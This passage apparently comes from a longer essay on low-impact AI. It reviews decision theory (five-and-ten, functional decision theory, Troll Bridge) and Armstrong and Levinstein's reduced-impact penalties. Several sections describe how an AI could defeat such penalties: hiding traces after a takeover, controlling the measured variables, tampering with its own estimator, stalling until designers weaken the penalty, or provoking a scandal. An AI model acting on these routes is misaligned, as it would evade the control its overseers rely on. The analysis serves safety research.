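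"I was on, and I did nothing" may be much harder to make sense of. It supposes that the same code, given the same observations, returned a different output, which is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 55. Researchers call this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual. Designers who use a null action as the baseline can run into this problem. They can avoid it by supposing instead that the program gave its usual output but a loose plug kept it from reaching the machinery, which is again a physical event.

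An AI with the never-on baseline still has to compare its own possible actions, and the five-and-ten problem can still arise there. But the problem does not affect the baseline as long as nothing in the world where the AI was never switched on depends on what its code would do.

That condition can fail. Suppose a wire merchant has a copy of the AI's code. A week before the launch, he predicts how much wire the AI will order and stocks that amount. If the start signal then fails, his stock still depends on what the AI would have ordered. To describe the world in which it was never switched on, the AI has to work out what the merchant predicted, which means working out its own decision while it is still making it. A copy of the AI already running in another city, or a replacement AI with the same policy, would raise the same difficulty.

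### Intervening on the action

Decision theories differ in how they build the imagined world for each action. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says these theories all start from the agent's current picture of the world, add the action, and adjust the rest to fit. Evidential decision theory, which conditions on the action, adjusts a lot, while causal decision theory adjusts as little as possible.

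Causal decision theory solves the five-and-ten problem itself by treating the agent's action as Pearl treats the sprinkler, as something set by intervention. Setting the action to "take ten" yields ten, so the agent takes the ten. Its knowledge of its own code makes no difference, because the intervention cuts the link between the code and the action.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) raise two objections. The first is that a detailed model of a computer has no single variable for "the action", only transistors. A designer can draw a boundary and call what crosses it the action, but the model may then leave out side effects of the computation, such as overheating.

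Soares and Fallenstein's other objection involves two identical deterministic programs that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner treats the other program's choice as fixed and assigns probability p to its cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the reasoner defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 when it could have had 2. Many decision theorists say that defecting is rational. Soares and Fallenstein think defecting is a mistake, because the calculation relies on cases in which identical programs do different things.

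The wire merchant example has the same problem. If the AI considers ordering a thousand coils and intervenes only on its own action, it imagines a merchant who has stocked one coil. A merchant who predicts orders well would never have stocked one coil for an order of a thousand, so the AI would be measuring its impact in a situation that cannot arise.

### Trying the other action now and then

Some doubt about what it will do spares the agent the division by zero, but the answer it gets may still be useless. No real program can be certain that its hardware works, so the probability of taking the ten is never quite zero. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays have damaged its circuits. When it conditions on taking that action, it concludes that it is damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. Similarly,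 an AI that reliably does its job might conclude that if it were idle it would be broken, and use the consequences of a broken AI as its baseline.

A better method is deliberate randomness. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each available action with some small probability, at moments it cannot predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it will sometimes take the ten and see the result. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this can teach an agent realistic expectations, but it learns the effects of acting unpredictably. They give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a theft that comes from a rare random impulse, and the theft might go unpunished, but a settled habit of stealing would lose the applicant the job. An agent that learned from random thefts would therefore overestimate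 the value of stealing.

Exploration also suits an impact penalty badly because the penalty is meant to stop certain actions from ever happening. The AI shouldn't learn the consequences of taking over the world by occasionally trying it. It could safely explore short periods of idleness, but it would learn little from them about a world in which it had been off for a year.

### Changing the output everywhere

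*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) deals with copies directly. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The copy computes the same function, so the agent compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and it cooperates.

This changes how the wire merchant affects the penalty. When the AI considers a thousand coils, it now supposes that he predicted a thousand and stocked them before the launch, both in the world where the AI runs and in the world where the signal fails. His large order therefore drops out of R, although he placed it only because of the AI's code. This picture of the merchant seems more realistic than the causal one for making decisions, but the penalty then leaves out any effect the AI has through other people's predictions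 of it. A designer who cares about such effects would have to count them separately.

Some philosophers also reject the decisions the theory recommends. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a person facing two transparent boxes. One holds a thousand dollars. The other holds a million if a very good predictor expected the person to leave the thousand, and otherwise nothing. The post argues that taking both is rational, since the person can see what is there and will certainly end up a thousand dollars richer than by leaving the thousand. Functional decision theorists would leave it, because people who reason that way usually find the million in the other box.

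A more basic difficulty is that the theory needs logical counterfactuals. The agent must suppose that a function returns ten when it in fact returns five, and somebody has to specify what else changes. Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to decide, for example, whether a copy written in another programming language would change too, or what would happen to an opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

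The standard philosophical account offers little help. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, discusses conditionals whose "if" part is impossible. On the orthodox view, all such conditionals are true. Whales are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. The orthodox view then makes it true that if whales were fish they would behave differently, and also that they would behave just as they do. By the same rule, a function that returns five would have earned ten dollars had it returned ten, and would also have earned nothing, so an agent cannot use these conditionals to choose.

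Soares and Fallenstein also examine a version that searches for proofs, going through the outcomes from best to worst and picking the first policy that provably leads to one. They apply it to a program that always chooses "low", though "medium" and "high" would lead to better outcomes. Since the program provably never chooses "medium", the sentence "if it chooses medium, the best outcome follows" is provable, and the procedure may recommend "medium" over "high". This reverses the error in the five-and-ten problem, where an action that will not happen looks worthless rather than ideal. The procedure does better when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy gives the best outcome, and would choose it, contradicting the first proof. So if its logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof.

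### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* argues that nobody will ever have a good theory of these suppositions, because anyone who reasons about a contradictory world for long enough will run into the contradiction. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then takes action X, though it thinks while deciding that it could take Y instead. Later it simulates A and finds, as expected, that A returns X.

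One of her alternatives, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened had the robot taken Y. The robot only has uncertainty about what it will do, which it can use to compare the options until it decides. Taylor acknowledges that spurious proofs are a problem again on this view, since the robot may become certain of its choice too early. She also finds it hard to see how one agent could judge another's decision, because one may already be certain of a choice that the other is still uncertain about. If somebody checked an AI's work afterwards and asked whether another plan would have had less impact, the question would have no answer.

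Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, which she calls policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some program B that returns Y, instead of A, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. This world contains no contradiction. It also blocks the spurious proof that the agent takes the five. That proof relies on the premise "my code is A", but an agent that supposes it takes the ten also supposes that it has different code.

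The drawback is that the past has to change, because somebody must have written B. For an impact penalty, this is similar to the choice between a blown fuse and a cancelled project. If the idle AI is a different program, its programmers did something different last year, and R would also include the consequences of that difference.

Abram Demski objected that such worlds may differ from ours in ways that lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields ten and going right yields five. The most likely world in which its code makes it go right despite that experience may be a very strange one, where going right might yield a hundred. The agent would then go right in our world, where it yields five. Taylor agreed that this was a problem but thought the rival view had a worse version of it, since it requires imagining that a program built to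 find the best option finds that "right" is best when it obviously isn't. Demski came to find her approach more plausible, though he still expected it to fail on his example. Taylor described her approach as not yet worked out.

One could limit the strangeness by making B identical to A except for one extra line, such as "in this situation, go right". But this leaves open which line to add, and Taylor herself noted that a Troll Bridge problem could penalize special cases like this.

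### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski based on results by Sam Eisenstat, challenges a popular solution to the five-and-ten problem called the "chicken rule". Under this rule, if an agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. An agent with consistent logic can therefore never prove in advance what it will do, which blocks the usual spurious proofs.

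In the story, an agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or wade through a stream and gain 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, leaving the agent with −10. In the simplest version, the reason counts as dumb if the agent's system of arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent tries to prove what payoff each action would bring, and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

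Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". Suppose T is provable and the agent crosses anyway. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing gives 0 or 10. Then its system has proved two incompatible things about crossing, so it is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if T is provable, T is true. By Löb's theorem, the system proves T, and the agent wades through the stream.

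An agent that acts only on proofs has some excuse for not crossing, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and so the agent cannot prove the bridge safe. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded. An agent that weighs probabilities should be able to accept a small risk and cross, but Demski shows that it can go wrong in the same way. In that version, the troll punishes a crossing caused by the chicken rule, and the agent becomes certain of disaster. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would mean a loss of only 0.000001.

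Random exploration fails too if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. A learner that gradually assigns probabilities to mathematical statements may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. An ordinary learner that does no logical reasoning is unaffected by the proof and keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic.

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because to cross, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should work out where it leads without assuming she must be mad to play it. Otherwise, she may avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks mad. The same principle seems right for a baseline. An AI that imagines itself idle should consider the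 effects of being idle and leave out whatever a malfunction would imply.

An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives the example without the troll, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. It presents the example as an objection to a conjecture by Garrabrant about logical counterfactuals. Demski concedes that the case may be too hard to solve and that real agents are unlikely to meet anything like it, but he uses it to test theories. In his exchange with Taylor, he claims that an agent could pass both this test and the five-and-ten problem if it treated conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio that can be 0/0.

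### Explaining counterfactuals by counterfactuals

All these proposals assume that some ways of imagining other worlds are better than others. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong asks what could justify that. He starts by asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a blog post. The natural answer, that such agents would do worse, compares how agents fare across possible worlds, so we need to know which worlds count as possible. If we choose those worlds by asking which choice would serve an agent best, our reasoning is circular. Leong concludes that counterfactuals can be explained only by using counterfactuals. He does not think this is fatal, since the alternative may be to stop at a point that has no justification.

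In January 2022 he offered a thousand dollars, in *$1000 USD prize*, for the best post engaging with the idea. The winner, tailcalled, answered in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes determine which survive. Organisms selected for achieving certain results will come to reason causally. On this account, we have sane counterfactuals because of something that actually happened, which can be described without mentioning any other world.

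Leong accepted the role of evolution but thought that both claims could be true. It is hard to explain why selection favoured some organisms without considering how the others would have fared. Another reply in the *$1000 USD prize* discussion linked to *What is a counterfactual?*, the introduction to Pearl's method with the game of chance. Leong thought this explanation was real but incomplete, because it doesn't cover cases with predictors. Others saw nothing special about counterfactuals here, since any attempt to justify our most basic ways of reasoning has to use those same ways of reasoning. By July 2022, in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong had moved from asking how one should reason in general to asking whether a particular piece of reasoning was correct.

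If Leong is right, an AI cannot discover the correct counterfactuals from a neutral starting point, and its designers have to build some in. This is less of a problem for "the signal failed" than for "this function returned something else". Signals do sometimes fail, so engineers can block some, let others through, and check the AI's predictions against the results. But no experiment can show them what happens when a fixed function returns a different value for the same input.

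## Switching the AI on through a noisy wire

Armstrong's favourite way of defining the world without the AI relies on a start signal that could fail. The signal travels down a wire that crosses a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If the signal gets through, the AI comes on, an outcome Armstrong and Levinstein call X. If it doesn't, the AI stays off, which they call ¬X ("not-X"). They count the AI's impact as low if the probable future given X is not too different from the probable future given ¬X.

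Armstrong developed the idea over several years. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, from 2012, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI that will act in the world. The code goes down a wire, and a chance event either lets it through or erases it. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a random process has an even chance of copying the code into the disciple. Armstrong describes this counterfactual as "firmly in the future, and firmly probabilistic". *Reduced impact AI* (Armstrong, 2013), which appeared nine months later, drops the master and has an electron on a noisy wire start the AI itself. The 2015 paper keeps that arrangement. Armstrong (2017) announced the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, calling it a write-up of the ideas he and others had had on the subject.

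### A comparison made before the event

The comparison takes the standpoint of someone who knows about the wire but not what will happen on it. From there both outcomes are possible, so ordinary conditional probability works:

P(A | ¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X)

Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and a flood next year has probability 0.3 if the AI stays off. The fraction is then 0.3 in a million divided by one in a million, which is 0.3. If the gas blocks one signal in a billion instead, both numbers shrink by the same factor and the answer is still 0.3. So the designers can make the AI almost certain to start, which they want anyway, without changing the baseline. The fraction becomes 0/0, as in the five-and-ten problem, only if the gas has exactly zero probability of blocking the signal.

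*Reduced impact AI* conditions on X or ¬X together with B, the background knowledge about the world from before the AI came on. B excludes the AI's own record, so it doesn't contain the hundred sensor readings that led a conditioning agent to believe in a stray current. The stray current therefore keeps its tiny probability, and in the ¬X world the AI is almost certainly off. That world also requires no miracle or altered past, because gas sometimes blocks signals. Armstrong calls ¬X "a perfectly acceptable physical situation". Even in a deterministic universe, it is enough that nobody can predict the gas from B.

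The AI could still spoil the comparison by using a fact that B leaves out, which is that the AI exists and is doing the calculation. Philosophers call reasoning from one's own existence anthropic reasoning. An AI that used it here would give ¬X a probability close to zero, because it would not be running if the signal had been blocked. Armstrong bans the AI's probability estimates from using this kind of reasoning. He relied on the ban when a commenter described an AI that watches its own output, infers that the signal must have failed, and concludes that the penalty no longer applies to it. Somebody still has to build an estimator that follows the ban. Armstrong thinks this should be fine if the estimator can simulate physics, and the question of who is running the simulation does not seem to arise in one that starts from B.

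Leaving out the record also affects how the AI has to choose. Before the event, the AI's future behaviour is a policy, and the probabilities given X average over everything it might observe. If a running AI has a record as specific as a hundred coin tosses, that record had a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ before the event. A drastic action taken only in response to that record can therefore shift the probabilities given X by no more than that amount. If the AI weighed this tiny penalty against its full present gain in u, the penalty would not restrain it. To prevent this, the designers have to calculate u from before the event as well, which shrinks the gain by the same factor. The master-and-disciple version does so automatically because the master makes its only choice before the chance event.

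### What the gas has to be like

In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong explains why X must be truly random. Suppose a politician who has promised to let the signal through makes the decision instead. The AI may then reason that he is more likely to block it in a world where he has a brain tumour, and the baseline acquires a sick politician. With a truly random X, nothing that happened earlier makes X more or less likely, so learning X says nothing about the past. Conditioning on X and setting X by hand then give the same result:

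P(V | X) = P(V | do(X))

where V is whatever we want to predict. So if the gas is random enough, the causal supposition that Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote gives the same baseline as their conditional probabilities.

The gas also shouldn't block the signal too rarely. If it blocks one signal in a trillion, and a saboteur cuts the wire before one launch in a million, a failed signal nearly always means sabotage. The designers can define ¬X as a failure caused by the gas, or they can use a gas that blocks the signal more often than saboteurs do. Another commenter worried about blackmail by anyone who learned the value of X, or who could persuade the AI that he might have. Armstrong replied that X should be as random as possible, ideally quantum. That stops people predicting X, but somebody could still break in afterwards and measure it, a point raised later in the discussion.

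Because the comparison is between probabilities, the AI doesn't need some of the knowledge that Pearl's procedure requires. The two models in the storm example differ on whether this particular storm would have struck without the AI. That difference doesn't matter here, because under both models the probability of a storm is one half whether the AI is on or off, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. The drawback is that the comparison doesn't count a storm that the AI's waste heat really did cause.

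Armstrong and Levinstein accept this drawback. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. They hold that this should not count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election. An AI that cannot foresee an effect cannot aim at it or avoid it, so penalising the effect would not change what the AI does.

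### Sorting worlds into cells

The AI's score is still U = u − μR, but R now has to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Comparing them world by world fails because a completely described world either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero given X or zero given ¬X. The measured distance would therefore be as large as possible even if the AI did nothing.

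Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse-graining, which means sorting the possible worlds into cells and ignoring differences within a cell. They choose a large number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. (The 2012 list included ticket prices for travelling circuses.) Two worlds belong to the same cell if all these variables have the same values. Writing V for the list of values, they suggest

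R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all the cells. R is thus the change in probability of whichever cell the AI affects most.

Here is an invented example with only one variable, whether the Shanghai index ends the year higher or lower, and with μ = 10.

| | P(higher) | P(lower) | R | u | U = u − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet plan | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
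| Takeover | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1 | −3.9 |

The quiet plan gains 0.6 and loses 0.2. The takeover completes the task perfectly, but it loses 4.9 and can gain at most 1, so the AI chooses the quiet plan.

An AI could easily fake a single variable. If it owned the exchange, it could toss a coin every December to decide which way the index moved, and R would be zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want millions or billions of variables. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and soon exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe, and the AI has to control all the variables at once. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in full control of the world could set every variable to any value, but the cells are meant to make it detectable earlier, while it is still taking control.

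The AI's own electricity consumption would be an unsuitable variable because it would reveal X directly. The whole county's consumption would work, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise. The definitions don't have to be exact. The "closing figures" can be whatever arrives on a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange has closed and the wire carries static. Commenters on the 2012 post replied that an AI could tamper with the sensor at the end of the wire, or with its own beliefs about the sensor. Armstrong agreed that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent model of the world, but he thought that defining iron or the Earth's atmosphere was strictly easier than defining love.

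The formula has a weakness when there are many cells. Without the AI, the world might be equally likely to end up in any of a thousand cells, and with the AI, in any of a thousand others. The AI would have changed the outcome completely, but no cell's probability would have moved by more than 0.001, so with μ = 10 the penalty would be only 0.01. With billions of variables, almost every cell starts with a minute probability, so the maximum difference is large only if the AI makes the future much more predictable. Adding up the differences across all the cells, much as *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* does, gives 2 in this example, the largest possible sum. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work, and with this many cells something like that seems necessary.

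Adding up the differences doesn't help with gambles, because a small probability of a huge impact can produce a low R, as a commenter on the 2013 post noticed. Suppose a plan has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, Shanghai included, and otherwise changes nothing. The two cells in the table fall to 0.49 each, and a new cell, "no index", gets 0.02. R is 0.02, and both R and the penalty are the same as for the quiet plan. An AI that expected to gain 0.6 from this plan would carry it out.

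### Hurricanes and sneezes

The small differences that coarse-graining hides can grow into large ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection to the 2012 post, predicting that an AI with this kind of penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its accidental effects and push the world back towards the baseline. In his example, someone asks the AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the reader sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out, and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

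Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that a sneeze hardly changes the probability anyone assigns to a hurricane. He suggested modelling the hurricane as the result of a very large number of tiny events, where changing any one of them reverses the outcome. If those events are a sneeze and a thousand others, and the AI is 99 per cent sure about each of the others, then each of the others multiplies the sneeze's influence by 0.98. Learning about the sneeze therefore changes the hurricane's probability by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion, so the AI would see nothing to correct.

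This reply requires the AI to estimate P(V | X), then P(V | ¬X), and only then subtract. If it estimated the size of the difference directly, it would reason that its presence is bound to move a hurricane somewhere, and it would expect a large difference without knowing where.

Another commenter, wedrifid, gave a case that Christiano's argument doesn't cover. The program halts only if a certain theorem is true. The AI can foresee that a proof would lead to new applied physics, then a new source of energy, and then a very different society. None of this is chaotic from the AI's point of view. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because the researchers would learn from the refusal how important the question was. Yudkowsky said this was the example he had been looking for, since a single foreseeable effect of this size is enough for his objection.

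Armstrong's answer was that an AI that foresees a large difference will output nothing. In the 2012 design, an empty output is the same as an erased one, so the AI isn't penalized for it, and the researchers learn nothing from it that they wouldn't also have learned from a failed wire. This seems to me to answer the safety objection in that design, but to leave an AI that stays silent whenever its help would matter. To get some useful work from the AI, Armstrong wanted variables that small influences affect unpredictably and large ones predictably, which he admitted was "a tall order".

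*Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong's next attempt, creates the chaos deliberately. The disciple works in a box full of useful machinery, and an antimatter bomb destroys the contents after an hour. A cloud of chaotically moving antimatter gas surrounds the box, so that nobody could trace later events back to small changes inside. The penalty only counts the future from two hours after the start. The disciple could easily escape, but an escape would show up in that future, while a paperclip made in the box and then annihilated would not. If the AI turns out to be better at predicting chaos than its designers assumed, it will foresee more differences, R will rise, and it will be more inclined to do nothing. Armstrong considers that a great security feature. One commenter complained that the explosion also destroys the paperclip. Armstrong left the problem of getting useful work out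 of the system for later.

### Stakes and shapes

Instead of asking which variables change, we can ask how much it matters whether the AI came on. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores worlds according to some possible goal, and a large collection of facts about the world. They then define

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

where E is the expected value, u′ is any of the utility functions, and S is any selection of the facts. A low R means that, whatever you care about and whatever else you know, hearing that the AI came on would barely alter your expectations. The set should contain something close to what people really value, and the designers might have an AI propose candidates. They must leave out any function that cares directly about X.

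This version handles gambles better. If one of the functions counts the people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction lowers its expected value by about 160 million. But someone has to choose a scale for each function. A function that counts people in thousands expresses the same goal but gives a penalty a thousand times smaller.

One suggestion from 2012 was to penalise the AI for changing how important facts are relative to one another. In a year without the AI, the name of the next American president matters more than the discovery that some intricate pattern of light and sound can hack a human mind. For an AI planning to seize power before the election, the discovery matters more. Armstrong thought this approach could be very powerful, but he had no clear way to measure importance.

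A further option ignores what the worlds contain and compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their averages, spreads and peaks. A powerful AI tends to make the future more concentrated around what it wants, and that should show. The obvious tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

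The sum runs over all worlds w. If some world is possible under P but impossible under Q, the fraction's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. Here P is the distribution given ¬X and Q is the distribution given X, so this is true of every world with a blocked signal. The divergence is therefore infinite whether the AI takes over the galaxy or does nothing. Grouping worlds into cells would make it finite, as long as every cell that is possible given ¬X is also possible given X. Armstrong and Levinstein instead consider related measures with an upper limit, such as bounded Bregman divergences, and leave open whether they would work.

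They also admit that comparing shapes has a weakness, because the AI might find an optimised future whose distribution looks ordinary. For example, a coin toss between two ways of conquering the world has the same shape as a coin toss between two uneventful years.

### Traces fifty years later

Suppose someone gives us a partial description of an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, and all the evidence that survives today cannot settle whether the person existed. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as a clear case of low impact. *Reduced impact AI* turns the idea into a penalty. It imagines a slice of the future, about fifty years after the start, and writes S for all the information in it, meaning the position and velocity of every particle with a little noise added. An ideal reasoner, P, with almost unlimited time and memory, examines S for signs that the AI once ran. P doesn't exist,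 so the AI uses its own limited estimator, P′, to predict what P would conclude. The penalty is proportional to

E′[P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)]

where E′ is the AI's expectation. A ratio close to 1 means that the future contains almost no evidence either way. For example, if S consisted only of the direction of the Shanghai index, the average ratio would be 1.0016 for the quiet plan above and 1.96 for the takeover.

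If the press films the launch, P will find traces of the AI whatever the AI does. Armstrong therefore puts the AI in a private room, and after an hour the designers overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously. The room is meant to give the AI the option of leaving no trace, not to hold it in. When one commenter asked how this improved on locking the AI up, Armstrong granted that the difference was small for the moment. Another commenter pointed out what seems to be the main attraction of the approach, which is that a cleverer AI is better at escaping from a locked room but also better at leaving no trace, if that is its goal.

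An ideal reasoner given the whole slice might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give P a growing random sample of the data and record the fraction, ρ, at which the expected likelihood ratio, in either direction, first exceeds 10. If the AI has changed the world drastically, a tiny sample is enough to detect it. They set R equal to ρ, but ρ shrinks as the impact grows, so a designer would have to reverse the measure, perhaps by using 1/ρ, before subtracting it from the score.

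Penalizing the AI for traces in year fifty gives it a reason to remove them before then. A commenter suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything to its predicted state. Armstrong replied that it would have to move all the materials back, recreate half a century of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories. Light showing what had really happened would already have left the solar system, where the AI could not catch it. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors to keep the light in, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong added that the designers could make the data less noisy further from the Earth, where the escaping light would be.

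The commenter wasn't fully convinced, and imagined an AI that let a comet break up into a cloud of dust and worked behind it for 49 years. Armstrong found this worth considering further. He also liked the idea of checking a second slice at sixty years, and proposed checking everything in between as well. His reply shows that hiding a takeover would be extraordinarily difficult, but it leaves the first 49 years outside the penalty, including whatever happened to people during that time. The rule he had proposed in 2012 deals with this more directly by basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so cleaning up later doesn't reduce it.

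Another commenter thought the amount of noise had to be exactly right, since too much would hide a takeover and too little would let P detect even an AI that had destroyed itself. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would work. Nobody could reconstruct an hour in a shaken room from minimal traces fifty years later, but an AI spreading across the universe would be obvious even through a lot of noise. If the designers add too little noise, the AI expects P to detect it and just keeps its penalty as low as it can.

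### Choosing μ

In the Shanghai example, μ = 10 was well inside the safe range. The quiet plan beats doing nothing when μ is below 30, and it beats the takeover when μ is above about 0.85. But the designers of a real system would not have the table. Armstrong and Levinstein think it would be unsafe to start with an enormous μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might lower μ through a million steps with no result, and the next step could jump over the safe range into the dangerous one.

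There may be no safe range. If people can see that the AI has done something, the news may affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy, in ways the AI can predict. If this raises the quiet plan's R from 0.02 to 0.3 and the rest of the table stays the same, the plan beats doing nothing only if μ is below 2, and beats the takeover only if μ is above about 2.1, so no value satisfies both conditions. As the designers turn μ down, the AI does nothing until μ reaches about 2.04, and then it takes over.

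A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* gave a general reason to expect this. People build an AI because they think its product will make a difference to the future, so a useful product tends to rule out a low R. To get around this, Armstrong proposes exempting chosen effects from the penalty.

Turning μ down step by step also gives the AI a reason to wait. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* compared the AI to a player who rejects a low offer to get a better one. If the AI expects its designers to respond to inaction by weakening the penalty, it can refuse to act until the penalty is too weak to restrain it, or until they notice what it is doing. Armstrong thought he could prevent this with a device he had proposed elsewhere, which stops an AI from cooperating with agents it has no contact with, such as its own later versions. He had already warned in the earlier post against AIs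 that use deliberate inaction to get people to set the penalty too low.

### Who estimates the probabilities

Every version of R uses probabilities that the AI works out for itself, so the AI could easily reduce the penalty by altering the estimator until it gives the same probabilities under X and ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI wouldn't do this, because it would judge the alteration with its current estimator, foresee that its altered self would have a large impact, and decide against it. They are not fully reassured, because this works only if R refers to the estimator in the right way. If the program defines the estimator as "the output of that box over there", the AI can change what is inside the box, and R will then be low by definition. Changing how data reaches the estimator might have the same effect.

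The 2013 proposal was to define the estimator by its source code. The code describes a fixed calculation, whose result stays the same whatever the AI does to its own machinery. This also makes U an ordinary utility function. Otherwise, U's value would depend on the AI's current opinions as well as on what happens. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that an agent with a goal that isn't an ordinary utility function will try to change that goal if it can. Armstrong and Levinstein cite his argument and say they don't know what such a goal would turn into, or whether the low-impact part would survive.

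The AI may be able to manipulate even a fixed estimator through its evidence, because the AI's actions help determine S. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could fill the slice with data designed to mislead P. Armstrong dismissed the commenter's physical methods of attack because P is a theoretical construction with no hardware to damage, but he agreed that the general point was worth thinking about. The commenter then asked which prior probabilities P would start from, since a superintelligent AI might know of a flaw in P's reasoning that its designers had never noticed.

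## What people and other AIs do if the switch fails

When the gas blocks the start signal, the AI stays off, and whatever the people who pressed the switch do next becomes part of the baseline. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein predict that these people will question their probability estimates and will probably just try to turn the AI on again. Either reaction can spoil the comparison between X and ¬X.

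### A failure too unlikely to believe

Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers think the gas blocks one signal in a million. They also allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have misunderstood the apparatus and it will never let a signal through. If they press the switch and nothing happens, a misunderstanding is about a thousand times more likely than a signal blocked by the gas. They could reasonably take the equipment apart, fire its designer, or start doubting the physics they relied on. But in the ¬X world their conclusion is wrong, because the gas did block the signal.

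The baseline then contains a scandal that doesn't happen when the AI starts normally. R counts the scandal's absence as part of the AI's impact, so the AI could reduce R by causing a scandal.

Armstrong proposed putting another gate in front of the gas. This first gate lets the signal through 99 per cent of the time. A signal that passes it reaches the gas, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. If the AI doesn't start, people can't tell whether the gate or the gas was responsible. The gate stops the signal with probability 0.01 and the gas with probability 0.99ε, so

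P(gate | failure) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

With ε = 10⁻⁶, this probability is 0.9999, so people will blame the gate after any failure and be wrong in about one of every ten thousand cases. The AI still uses the gas to define ¬X, but the people in the ¬X world now behave as they would after an ordinary gate failure. In the example above, the probability that they have misunderstood the apparatus falls from 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent.

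The remedy works only if people know about the 1 per cent risk and take it seriously enough to plan for it. They must also be unable to tell which part failed for the whole period the penalty covers. If an engineer opens the casing a week later and finds that the gas blocked the signal, they will be as astonished as before. Armstrong excludes cases where the failure would be a disaster, such as the release of a dangerous AI, because a 1 per cent chance of that is far too high.

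For the impact penalty alone, a single gate that blocks one signal in a hundred might work just as well, because people would be ready for it to fail. The extra gate is more useful in designs that need the event defining the baseline to be very rare.

### What the AI concludes from a blocked signal

The first gate hides the cause of a failure only from people. When the AI works out what follows from ¬X, it may reach the same conclusion as the astonished engineers. A forum user called Chantiel raised a version of this problem with a half-silvered mirror, which may or may not let a photon through. The statement "the photon got through" leaves open how photons and mirrors interact, so conditioning on it raises the probability of any theory in which photons get through more easily. The X and ¬X worlds may then differ in their laws of physics as well as in whether the AI runs.

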